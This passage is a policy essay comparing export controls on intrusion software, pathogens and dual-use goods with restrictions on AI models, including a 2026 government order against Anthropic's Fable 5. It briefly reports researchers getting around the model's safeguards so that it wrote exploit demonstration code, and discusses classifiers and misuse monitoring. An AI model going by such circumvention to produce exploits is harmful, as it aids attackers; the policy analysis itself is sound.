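The next case is closer to the problem AI developers face, because the list covered knowledge that people share every day. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 at the time, that agree on common control lists and write them into their own laws. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded by getting the group to add "intrusion software" to its lists in 2013 (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls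 on Surveillance Tools*).

The entry defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract data or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The negotiators controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the products that generate, operate or deliver it, but not the software itself. Surveillance companies sell these products to police forces.

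The word "technology" caused much of the trouble because it covers know-how. A researcher who finds a security flaw has to explain how to exploit it before anyone can fix it. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the US delegation, told CyberScoop that even a white paper on an intrusion technique would have needed an export licence (*The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*). That may overstate the problem, because US export rules exempt published information. But the exemption does not cover the private reports that researchers usually make first, so that criminals do not learn of a flaw before the repair is ready.

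The definition also covered legitimate products that work like spyware. Security programs hook into other software and alter how it runs, and automatic updaters change a program on instructions from outside. According to an analysis in Just Security, countries would struggle to write rules that covered the spyware FinFisher but not updaters or information about vulnerabilities.

In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed even broader rules. They would have required licences for commercial products that test a network's defences by attacking it. They might also have required a licence to send any exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) abroad, or even to give one to a foreign national. The proposal contained no exception for security research. The department withdrew it because so many security companies and digital rights groups objected.

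American negotiators then tried to change the international wording. They failed in December 2016 and succeeded a year later. The new text narrowed the control from anything designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software to software designed for its "command and control". It also exempted updates that a system's owner has authorised, and technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) explains that disclosure includes sharing and analysing a flaw with those responsible for fixing it.

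These last exemptions depend on what someone intends to do with the knowledge. Moussouris said arms control specialists disapprove of that approach because it is too easy to get around. A spyware company could describe its work as research. She and her colleagues won the argument by using technical examples to show how much ordinary work the old wording covered. During a worldwide attack such as WannaCry in 2017, defenders in many countries exchange the attackers' tools within hours, faster than any licensing office could approve the exchanges.

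It is unclear how much research the 2013 wording actually prevented. The United States had paused its own implementation, but Moussouris wrote in The Hill that every other member had already put the control into national law. If the wording was as destructive as its critics feared, the damage should have been visible in Europe. Moussouris described self-censorship, even in the United States, and researchers who were unsure of the law may well have kept quiet. But this testimony comes from people who wanted the rule changed, and it isn't backed by any count of delayed repairs or abandoned projects. The wording was plainly too broad, but it may have done little harm before it was corrected.

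The correction was also incomplete. Symantec, a security company, said the definition of intrusion software was still much too broad. The United States later adopted a version with the exemptions. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the law firm Akin Gump calls that version complex because it tries to stop malicious exports while broadly permitting legitimate ones. Official guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) contains at least 30 questions and answers, including one on whether a company may send a testing tool to a customer in certain restricted countries to help the customer improve its security.

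### Pathogens

The US list of "select agents", which applies mostly within the country, names the pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under federal supervision. It began after Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier in 1995 by pretending to run a laboratory. No law stopped a private citizen from acquiring them, and prosecutors could convict him only of wire fraud. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the government committee that designed the first rules, recounts this history in *Pathogen Security*.

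Those rules, in force from 1997, covered 42 agents and applied only to laboratories that sent or received them. After someone posted anthrax spores in 2001 and killed five people, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium. The government could not supply a complete list, because laboratories that had made no recent transfers did not have to register. New laws in 2001 and 2002 therefore extended the rules to possession and required background checks on everyone with access.

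The list also grew, reaching 79 entries by 2008, according to *Trimming tiers* (2025). Congress had added diseases of animals and plants, some of which officials chose largely for the economic damage they could cause. The list also covers DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026). For years the same security rules applied to every entry, so a laboratory studying one of the milder agents had to meet the same requirements as one working on Ebola.

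In 2010, Dias and colleagues examined how this had affected research in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola with the research money spent, before and after 2002. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list. The last column below shows how many times more each paper cost after 2002.

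| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, which was not listed, also became more expensive, so the rules cannot be responsible for the whole increase. If costs for anthrax and Ebola would otherwise have risen as they did for *Klebsiella*, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. The anthrax increase is still large, but the Ebola increase is small enough that other causes could easily explain it.

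There were many other causes. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories cost far more than work on cells in a dish, and the price of laboratory animals had risen. Funding for these pathogens also jumped after the anthrax letters. A sudden jump in funding probably produces fewer papers per dollar with or without new rules, because new teams need time to build laboratories and learn the field. *Klebsiella* had no such jump, so it is a poor control for this effect.

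Other results in the study do not fit with a field in decline. The number of papers rose, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, although many soon left. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola but fewer on anthrax, and the drop in anthrax collaboration came in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules had little direct effect on that work. The publication counts cannot show whether scientists were staying well clear of what the rules covered, as the magnet seller did, or whether something other than the rules caused the drop.

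Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told *The Scientist* that under the rules some researchers needed twice as long to do the same work, and that grant money was going on guards, cameras and walls. Scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Grant's report, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, also quotes Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist who had waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter a top-security laboratory. By 2010 newcomers were waiting six to nine months to begin training, partly because the Army had added rules of its own. Hensley's laboratory had spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan.

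This was defensive research, which the country wanted more of after 2001. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have warned that the select-agent rules may impede work that could protect against biological threats. Even so, in one survey that Morse cites, 93% of investigators said these agents should be regulated, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules.

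In 2010 President Obama ordered a change that a federal advisory board had recommended the year before. Officials shortened the list to about 65 agents and put 13 of them, including Ebola, anthrax and smallpox, in a top tier with stricter security. This added protection for the agents that would do the most harm in an attack, without imposing it on researchers who worked with the others. Anthrax researchers benefited less because anthrax was in the top tier.

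Control lists can also omit dangerous things, and shortening them does not fix that. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the genetic rules cover whole genomes but not shorter dangerous sequences. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) argues that developers should test what such models enable someone to do, such as making a virus spread more easily, rather than organise their tests around lists of pathogens. Its reason is that modern biotechnology can move a dangerous trait from one organism to another.

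### Security benefits and the time to correct mistakes

The pathogen rules have the best evidence of a benefit, but it is weak. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts of select agents, and only one shipment went missing in 3,412 transfers. The FBI concluded that a shipping company had accidentally destroyed it. But nobody kept comparable records before the rules, so there is no way to tell how many thefts they prevented. A list of organisms also does little to stop someone who already has permission to handle them, and the government traced the 2001 anthrax to what was presumably a federal laboratory. Many of the listed agents also occur in nature, where a trained microbiologist could collect them.

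The case for the satellite controls rested largely on the Chinese launch failures. These showed that engineers could pass on missile know-how during a satellite sale, but they didn't show that listing every satellite component would prevent it. In 2020, Hoffner was still calling for research into whether the controls had slowed China's space programme. Supporters of the intrusion-software control wanted to keep spyware from repressive governments. The European Union had added the control to its own list by 2015, but according to Hinck, reports of European companies selling such tools to Middle Eastern rulers continued. Some of those sales may have been licensed, since the control required government permission for exports but did not ban them.

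Because the benefits were so uncertain, the speed of correction mattered a good deal. Satellites stayed on the Munitions List for more than 15 years after the 1998 law took effect. The intrusion-software wording lasted four years. For pathogens, the presidential order came eight years after the 2002 law, and laboratories got guidance on the new top tier about two years after that.

These differences seem to depend more on who had to agree to a change than on how much harm the controls did. Satellite companies waited longest, even though they had government surveys to support their case and security researchers, who waited least, had almost no figures. Only Congress could undo its law on satellites, and few members wanted to look soft on China. Changing the Wassenaar text required the consent of some 40 governments, but most had no stake in keeping the mistake, and the researchers could show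 them exactly which words were wrong. Health officials could change the pathogen list themselves and had a legal duty to review it every two years, yet it kept growing until the president told them to shorten it. Officials had little reason to remove a pathogen, because they would take the blame if someone later used it, and the burden of leaving it on the list fell on laboratories.

AI developers can move much faster, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology rules about two months after launch, but they face the same lopsided incentive.

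## Catch-all controls: restricting by purpose instead of subject

In the years before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq made chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles partly with low-level commercial goods that no control list covered. With lists alone, officials could close such gaps only by adding more goods, and a list of everything useful to such a programme would have covered much of ordinary industrial trade.

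Governments responded with *catch-all controls*, which restrict an export because of its purpose. A company can sell an unlisted item without a licence unless it knows that the buyer wants the item for weapons. These controls can stop the sale of any item, however ordinary, without burdening the honest customers who make most purchases, but only if the seller can tell which customers are honest.

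### How the American rules work

Brian Nilsson, then a senior export policy analyst at the US Commerce Department, described the history of these controls in a speech, *"Catch All" Controls* (2000). By the 1970s officials had realised that even one of the world's broadest control systems did not stop people from making weapons with common goods. In the early 1980s they introduced catch-all controls on items intended for nuclear weapons, reactors and fuel. Under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), they extended the controls to chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles because of what they had learned about Iraq.

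At the same time, the Cold War was ending and the government was removing goods from its lists. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By then, over 95% of American exports were items that the export rules covered but the Commerce list did not name, and the catch-all applies mostly to these. The government could therefore keep some control over nearly all exports while licensing very few of them. It is unclear how strong that control was, because the number of licences fell as a result of the shorter lists, and nobody can count the dangerous sales that sellers failed to notice.

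The basic rule depends on what the exporter knows. The current Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) version for chemical and biological weapons, *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, requires a licence for any item the exporter knows someone will use to design, make, store or maintain such weapons anywhere in the world. None of the usual exceptions applies, and BIS refuses the licence if the export would make a material contribution to the weapons.

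Under the export rules, "know" includes having reason to believe. According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, the rules have counted "an awareness of a high probability" as knowledge since 1996, and American anti-bribery law does the same. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller ignored the evidence or deliberately avoided seeing it.

A seller with no such evidence does not have to look for it. Under BIS guidance, companies may take a customer's word unless they notice a "red flag", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags include a customer who offers cash for something very expensive, turns down routine training, or wants a product without knowing how it performs. A company that notices a red flag must look into it. If the explanation holds up, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the company must drop the sale or send BIS the facts and wait.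 Companies also must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning what a product is for.

When these rules began, exporters complained that they could not tell which buyers worried the government, so the government started telling them. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular sale, or any sale of certain items to a certain buyer, needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in a weapons programme. It can also tell the company orally, if it follows up in writing within two working days, or publish the buyer's name, which puts every exporter on notice. A company is still responsible for what it knows, even if BIS has not contacted it.

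When a government publishes the names of restricted buyers, part of the catch-all becomes a list again, this time of buyers instead of goods, and that list also has to be kept up to date. In July, S&P Global (2026) cited a think tank's finding that BIS had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

EPCI also restricts what Americans may do for a weapons programme, even if no American goods are involved. For missile projects in certain countries, the Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology* (2001) counts financing, freight forwarding and transport as help that needs a licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) bars Americans from any contract, service or job that they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons. A list of subjects could hardly achieve this, because the general laboratory skills that an attacker may lack are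 too ordinary to list. Under this rule, an American who knows that the skills will directly assist such weapons may not provide them.

### The European version

The European Union and Australia copied the idea of catch-all controls in 1995, followed by Japan in 1996 and Russia in 1999. The EU's version is now in *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*, lists three purposes for which unlisted goods need authorisation: chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that left the EU without permission. Exporters also need authorisation for surveillance technology that buyers are likely to use for repression. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software had tackled the same problem by restricting a subject rather than a purpose.

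In the United States, an exporter who knows that an item is intended for use in weapons automatically needs a licence. In the EU, the requirement normally begins when a national authority informs the exporter of such a use. Exporters who discover a dangerous use themselves must notify the authority, which then decides whether they need a licence.

Member states may go further and require a licence when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" such a use. A notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that at least a dozen have done so, including Ireland, Italy, Austria and Sweden, while Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. An exporter who suspects such a use may therefore need a licence in Austria but not in Germany.

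It is hard to tell from official totals how often authorities use the rule. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's approach to export controls of dual-use items* (2025) describes a rise in both authorisations and denials since 2021, but for dual-use goods as a whole. The University of Liège's *2021 EU dual-use export control statistical update* notes that official trade statistics have no category for dual-use goods, which makes it hard to estimate even how much unlisted trade the catch-all could affect.

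### What the seller has to guess

A catch-all control depends on how well the seller knows the buyer. BIS's red flags identify buyers with poor cover stories. A purchasing agent who sets up a plausible company, orders goods that suit it and accepts the training offered with them raises no red flags, and the seller then has no duty to check further. The Department of Commerce admitted in 2001 that cases under the "knowing" standard were difficult to detect, investigate and prosecute. Such cases are difficult because prosecutors have to prove what a company knew as well as what it shipped.

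The rule also leaves a judgement about national security to a company's sales office instead of officials. The company may face penalties if it wrongly goes ahead, but loses only a sale if it wrongly refuses. BIS expected companies to respond to these incentives, writing in a 2004 proposal, *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor*, that a company with reason to believe there was a problem would either apply for a licence or give up the deal.

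BIS found only 149 businesses that had applied in 2003 for licences that depended on knowledge of the user or use. This may mean that the rule interferes with very few honest sales. But sellers may also be quietly dropping doubtful sales, which no one counts, as the American magnet company did with its Canadian customer.

Lawyers have complained that the standard is vague. Export Law Blog, discussing charges against a company called Amplifier Research, objected that the definition leaves unclear when a company "knows" something, and whether it knows everything each of its employees knows. BIS partly addresses this in its guidance, where it warns that it can hold a firm responsible for an employee's knowledge.

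The 2004 proposal would have gone further. BIS wanted to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not", raise the number of red flags from 12 to 23, and protect companies that reported a red flag and its resolution before shipping. The proposal seems to have had little effect, since the current guidance still opens with the 12 original flags, and the seven additions concern military and space parts or advanced computing.

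More precise rules would have had a drawback too, because smugglers can read the red flags that BIS has to publish for thousands of sellers. AI developers run their own classifiers, so they can keep their warning signs private.

### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and given Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive computer security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one of them, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

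The two sides disagree about what happened next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read a specific piece of software and fix its flaws.

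The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic on June 12. Its central demand was that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times. Lutnick did not explain why this was necessary, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

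The order covered a customer in Paris. It also covered a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, because export law can treat sharing technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that night it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

The controls lasted 18 days. On June 18 four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what criteria he would use to restore access. On June 26 he allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change that list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*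 (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The classifier affects what every user can ask, although the original restriction was on who could use the model. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and quick warning of serious misuse. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals.

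The order probably prevented very little uplift. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the demonstration that had caused the alarm. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so the government could check the claim.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers had tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough for this model, but Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter.

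The harm was easier to see. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems, although it was meant to stop attackers. The approved partners, who used Mythos 5 only for defence, lost access to it for two weeks.

### The legal dispute

The Commerce Department had already used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But those letters concerned specific buyers who might be involved in weapons work.

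Lutnick relied partly on a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The risk from Russian military intelligence does not explain why Canadians should lose access. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

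The lawyers also disagreed about whether using a model over the internet is an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, thought the government's authority was at least plausible. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But Fable's weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign staff, including some researchers it might need to fix the problem.

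The government could also argue that dangerous answers are exports, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That theory matches the fear of cyberattacks, but it supports a ban only on dangerous answers. To justify banning all answers on that theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough. Otherwise it would need the broadest theory, that any use of the model is an export.

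Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that theory a considerable stretch. Users send and receive text but never see the weights or the source code, and BIS itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The rules also do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a programmer can, with difficulty, work back from it to the source code. That weakens a reply the government could make, that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers.

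BIS had also concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it. The critics have the stronger argument, at least against an order as broad as Lutnick's.

Officials may have chosen this tool because it was fast. In 2000, Nilsson described a review by several agencies before the government informed an exporter. Kessler told the committee that no such review had preceded the letter to Anthropic and that none was required. *The Anthropic episode*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests that the order covered foreigners everywhere mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That seems likely, since officials wanted a model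 they considered unsafe off the market and the law available to them restricts access by nationality.

The result had the form of a catch-all control but lacked the specificity that keeps such controls narrow. Lutnick did not identify a suspicious user or say which military use he feared.

### Judging purpose from a conversation

An AI developer could try to copy EPCI more closely by building a model that would discuss any subject but stop helping once there was reason to believe the user meant harm. A student could then ask about virology. If a user had revealed a plan for an attack, the model would refuse to help even with keeping cells alive, which no sensible list of forbidden topics would include.

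Restricting by purpose is difficult because a chatbot often has only the text in front of it. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners in June, and a user's intentions are much harder to check than their citizenship.

This leaves a chatbot far from the exporter's standard. In the invented example from earlier, 100 of a million biology questions are harmful. Suppose a warning sign is 100 times as common in harmful questions as in harmless ones. That would be an excellent signal, but a question that shows it would still have only about a 1% chance of being harmful. For an even chance, the sign would have to be about 10,000 times as common in harmful questions as in harmless ones.

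A developer that waited for a "high probability" of harm would therefore block little except requests that openly state a harmful purpose. To prevent a catastrophe, it has to act on much weaker suspicion, and most of the people it then suspects are honest. This is one reason developers restrict by subject instead. For example, Anthropic's classifiers block requests to find security vulnerabilities, even though the user may well be a defender.

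Some of BIS's red flags do have counterparts in a conversation, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Red flag for an exporter | Possible counterpart in a chat | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer will not say what the product is for | The user avoids explaining why they want to know | Unpublished research or a private illness |
| The order does not fit the buyer's business | The request does not fit the job the user claims to have | A new project or a hobby |
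| The buyer does not know how the product performs but still wants it | The user lacks the basics but asks for an advanced step | The user is a student |
| The shipping route makes no sense | The user keeps rewording a question that the model has refused | The model was wrong to refuse |

The third sign is probably the least useful, because most people use chatbots to ask about things they do not yet understand. Several signs together are much better evidence than one. Two independent signs, each 100 times as common in harmful questions as in harmless ones, would be enough for an even chance of harm. But real signs are rarely independent. For example, a nervous graduate student with an unpublished project might show the first, second and fourth together.

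An exporter who notices a red flag has to ask the customer about it, but similar questions in a chat with an AI model produce less reliable answers. Export rules prohibit misrepresentation, so a customer who lies takes a legal risk, and the goods still have to go to a real address. An anonymous AI user can start a new conversation and give a more convincing explanation. A stated purpose should therefore carry little weight without supporting evidence, such as the identity checks that developers have begun to use for scientists.

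The rule against self-blinding is easier to apply. Some warning signs appear only across many conversations, and a developer that keeps no records will miss them. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study and counter attempts to get around the safeguards, and it also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. It says this policy hurts it with customers. The records also include questions from people asking about their own illnesses, and by the time a pattern emerges, the model has already answered. Developers of open models cannot monitor for misuse this way because they never see what people ask.

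The "is informed" letter may be more useful to AI developers in its original form. Intelligence agencies sometimes know that a group is trying to build a weapon even when nothing in its questions would reveal this. They could warn developers about that group, which would restrict far fewer people than the June order did. But the warning would help only if developers could recognise the group's members among their users.

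## Deemed exports: when sharing knowledge counts as exporting it

Catch-all controls depend on what the recipient intends to do, but American export law also has a rule that depends on who the recipient is, even when nothing leaves the country. A foreign engineer who learns to make a controlled component in a California laboratory can later take that knowledge home. The law therefore treats telling the engineer as an export to the engineer's home country, called a *deemed export*. This rule is why the June 2026 order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

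The deemed export rule is the export control most like a restriction on an AI model, because it governs what one person may explain to another.

### The elements of the rule

*The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, defines a deemed export as the release of dual-use (military and civilian) technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States.

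Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, people can "release" technology by handing over documents, by talking about it, or by letting someone inspect a machine closely enough to learn how it works. Giving a foreign student access to a controlled machine is not itself a deemed export, but a professor may need a licence to explain the machine to that student.

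"Foreign national" excludes permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. For a foreign national, the employer checks whether sending the same technology to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency would require a licence. Sharing it with a Canadian usually doesn't require one.

The rule used to depend on what the person sharing the information knew, as the catch-all does. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), sharing information inside the country counted as an export before 1994 only if that person knew or intended that it would go abroad. Companies asked for clearer wording, and officials dropped that test. Employers no longer had to guess what their staff were planning. But the rule now covered all foreign nationals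 on temporary visas, including those who posed no risk, and excluded permanent residents, even though they can travel home freely.

There is a good argument for ignoring intentions. The advisory committee quotes American counterintelligence officials, who found that most foreign students and academics had nothing to do with technology theft. Of those who did try to steal something, the vast majority had not come to the United States to do so. They took information for money, scientific acclaim or patriotism after finding that they had access to it and that it was in demand abroad, so an employer who asked about their plans on the first day would have learned nothing useful.

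Other members of the international export control groups do not license deemed exports. They rely mainly on visa checks, intelligence and intellectual property law. The United States can therefore change this rule without their agreement, which it could not do with the Wassenaar wording on hacking tools.

### Exemptions for open knowledge

The rule would affect much of American university science if it had no exemptions. It exempts published information, such as the contents of a journal, library or public website, and what a university teaches in a course listed in its catalogue. It also exempts the results of *fundamental research*, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions.

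The research exemption follows National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any results it needs to control. In November 2001, less than two months after the September 11 attacks, the president's national security adviser confirmed that the directive remained in force.

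These exemptions depend on how open the knowledge is, not how dangerous. In the inspector general's example, a Chinese graduate student can work on dengue virus with an American researcher without a licence, as long as the researcher intends to publish. A university can also teach foreign students to design and make high-performance machine tools, some of which are useful for building nuclear weapons. A company that taught the same material as a proprietary course would need a licence.

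Biology has the same pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance for laboratories, *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, gives research on the typhoid bacterium as an example of exempt work, because the university publishes the results. Its example of work that is not exempt is anthrax research with limits on publication. Without those limits, the anthrax research would also count as fundamental research. The bureau also says that results of fundamental research stay exempt when the partner is on its export blacklist.

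A scientist who agrees to keep a dangerous result private may therefore bring it under export control, while a colleague who publishes a similar result does not. Exempting published work makes some sense, because there is no point in stopping a foreign student in the United States from learning something that people abroad can already look up.

But the research exemption applies before publication, when people in Beijing can't yet look up the results. The inspector general objected that anyone could claim they plan to publish and later decide not to. Under the current regulations, results become controlled once someone decides to restrict them, but by then the student may already know them.

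The experiments with novices suggested that published knowledge can still provide uplift, so an AI developer that exempted everything published from its restrictions would leave much of that uplift available.

Export officials have made a few exceptions of their own. If a computer file for making a gun is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, it stays under export controls even after someone posts it online. This is probably because the machine supplies most of the skill, while someone who reads about gunmaking still has to learn to do it.

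### The dispute over "use"

The research exemption covers a project's results but not the know-how used to produce them. A professor may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled machine to a foreign student, even if the student will use the machine only for open research. US rules define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and the need for a licence has depended largely on whether the "and" means that the information must cover all six.

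The regulations define the "use" of equipment as its operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Licensing officials took this to mean that know-how counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six, so a student who learns only to operate, maintain and repair a machine needs no licence.

One person is unlikely to do all six tasks, so under the officials' reading the control would almost never apply. In 2004 the inspector general called for a new definition and argued that any one of the six should be enough. The Commerce list includes fermenters of 20 litres or more because of their possible role in biological weapons. Two of the nine universities that the inspector general's staff visited had fermenters of 250 and 300 litres, in facilities usually open to any student or employee.

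The "and" makes more sense for machines that go abroad than for those in a shared laboratory. A foreign buyer needs to be able to do all six things, and officials normally approve them together. In a shared laboratory, students run the machine and someone else repairs it. Two of the international control groups also use "and", but the other two, which deal with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, use "or" or a plain list.

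The advisory committee later pointed out that "and" also allows two people to split the six functions between them. Each can learn three without a licence, and together they know all six. This is an unusually simple example of the problem of combining harmless pieces.

A slightly stricter rule would not solve the problem. If a licence were required for any four of the six functions, two people could still learn three each without one. If it were required for any three, three people could learn two each, and if for any two, six people could learn one each. Only a rule that covers each function separately, as "or" would, closes the gap completely.

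Such a rule would also have covered ordinary teaching. In March 2005 the Commerce Department asked for comments on changing "and" to "or". It also asked about judging people by their country of birth as well as their current citizenship, which would have affected tens of thousands of Canadians born in China. It received 311 comments. Physics Today's *Proposed export restrictions withdrawn* (2006) reports that university officials expected the change to "or" to take hundreds of hours of staff time and cost millions of dollars, because a foreign researcher would have needed a licence even for basic operation of listed equipment.

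That estimate came from the people who would have had to do the work, and nobody tested it. According to the laboratory guidance, general operating manuals are usually public, and public information is exempt. The "or" wording might therefore have required fewer licences than universities feared, but they would still have had to check each listed machine against each foreign student's nationality to find out.

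The department withdrew both ideas on May 31, 2006. It concluded that a person's choice of citizenship is a better indication of their loyalties than their place of birth, and that requiring all six functions suited the purpose of the control. It then set up the advisory committee to review the whole rule.

### Few applications and fewer refusals

Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, chaired the committee. Its members came from industry, universities and government, and included a former deputy director of the CIA. Their report opens by quoting McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Bundy said that people who guard their toothbrushes and diamonds "with equal zeal" will probably "lose fewer toothbrushes and more diamonds".

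The committee thought the Commerce list included too many unimportant items, such as police handcuffs, hunting rifles and mass-market computers. Industry had asked for a shorter list. But when the government invited companies to propose one, no company wanted to admit that its own technology was not critical, and their combined suggestions came to more than 600 pages.

Employers applied for only about 900 deemed-export licences a year, and officials refused almost none. The figures below come from the committee, whose count of refusals matches the inspector general's for the years both cover.

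| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 706 | 84% | 4 |
| 2003 | 846 | 92% | 9 |
| 2004 | 995 | 87% | 6 |
| 2005 | 707 | 89% | 4 |
| 2006 | 865 | 87% | 1 |

Officials refused 24 of 4,119 applications, or about one in 170. They returned most of the other unapproved applications because they were incomplete or unnecessary. Three companies submitted 54% of the applications processed in 2006, and most applications concerned telecommunications, electronics or powerful computers.

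Prosecutions were even rarer. According to counterintelligence officials, only one deemed-export case had ever gone to trial. In that case, an American company had trained three Chinese employees in controlled manufacturing technology without licences. The Chinese government controlled the company through its main shareholder. The officials believed that a significant amount of protected technology was leaving the country this way each year. They said there were few cases because a transfer is hard to observe when no goods move. To prove one, investigators usually need an informant who can say what the parties knew.

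### Waste or deterrence

The low refusal rate could mean that the licensing was mostly wasted effort. Officials spent about 40 days on a typical application, not counting time on hold, and then nearly always approved it. As with satellites, the government was mainly delaying things it considered harmless.

But a successful deterrent would also produce a low refusal rate. An employer who expects a refusal does not apply, and instead hires someone else or keeps the foreign employee away from the sensitive work. Officials also attached conditions to almost every licence, typically limiting the technical level of what the person could learn. The rule's important effects might therefore be these conditions and the applications it discouraged.

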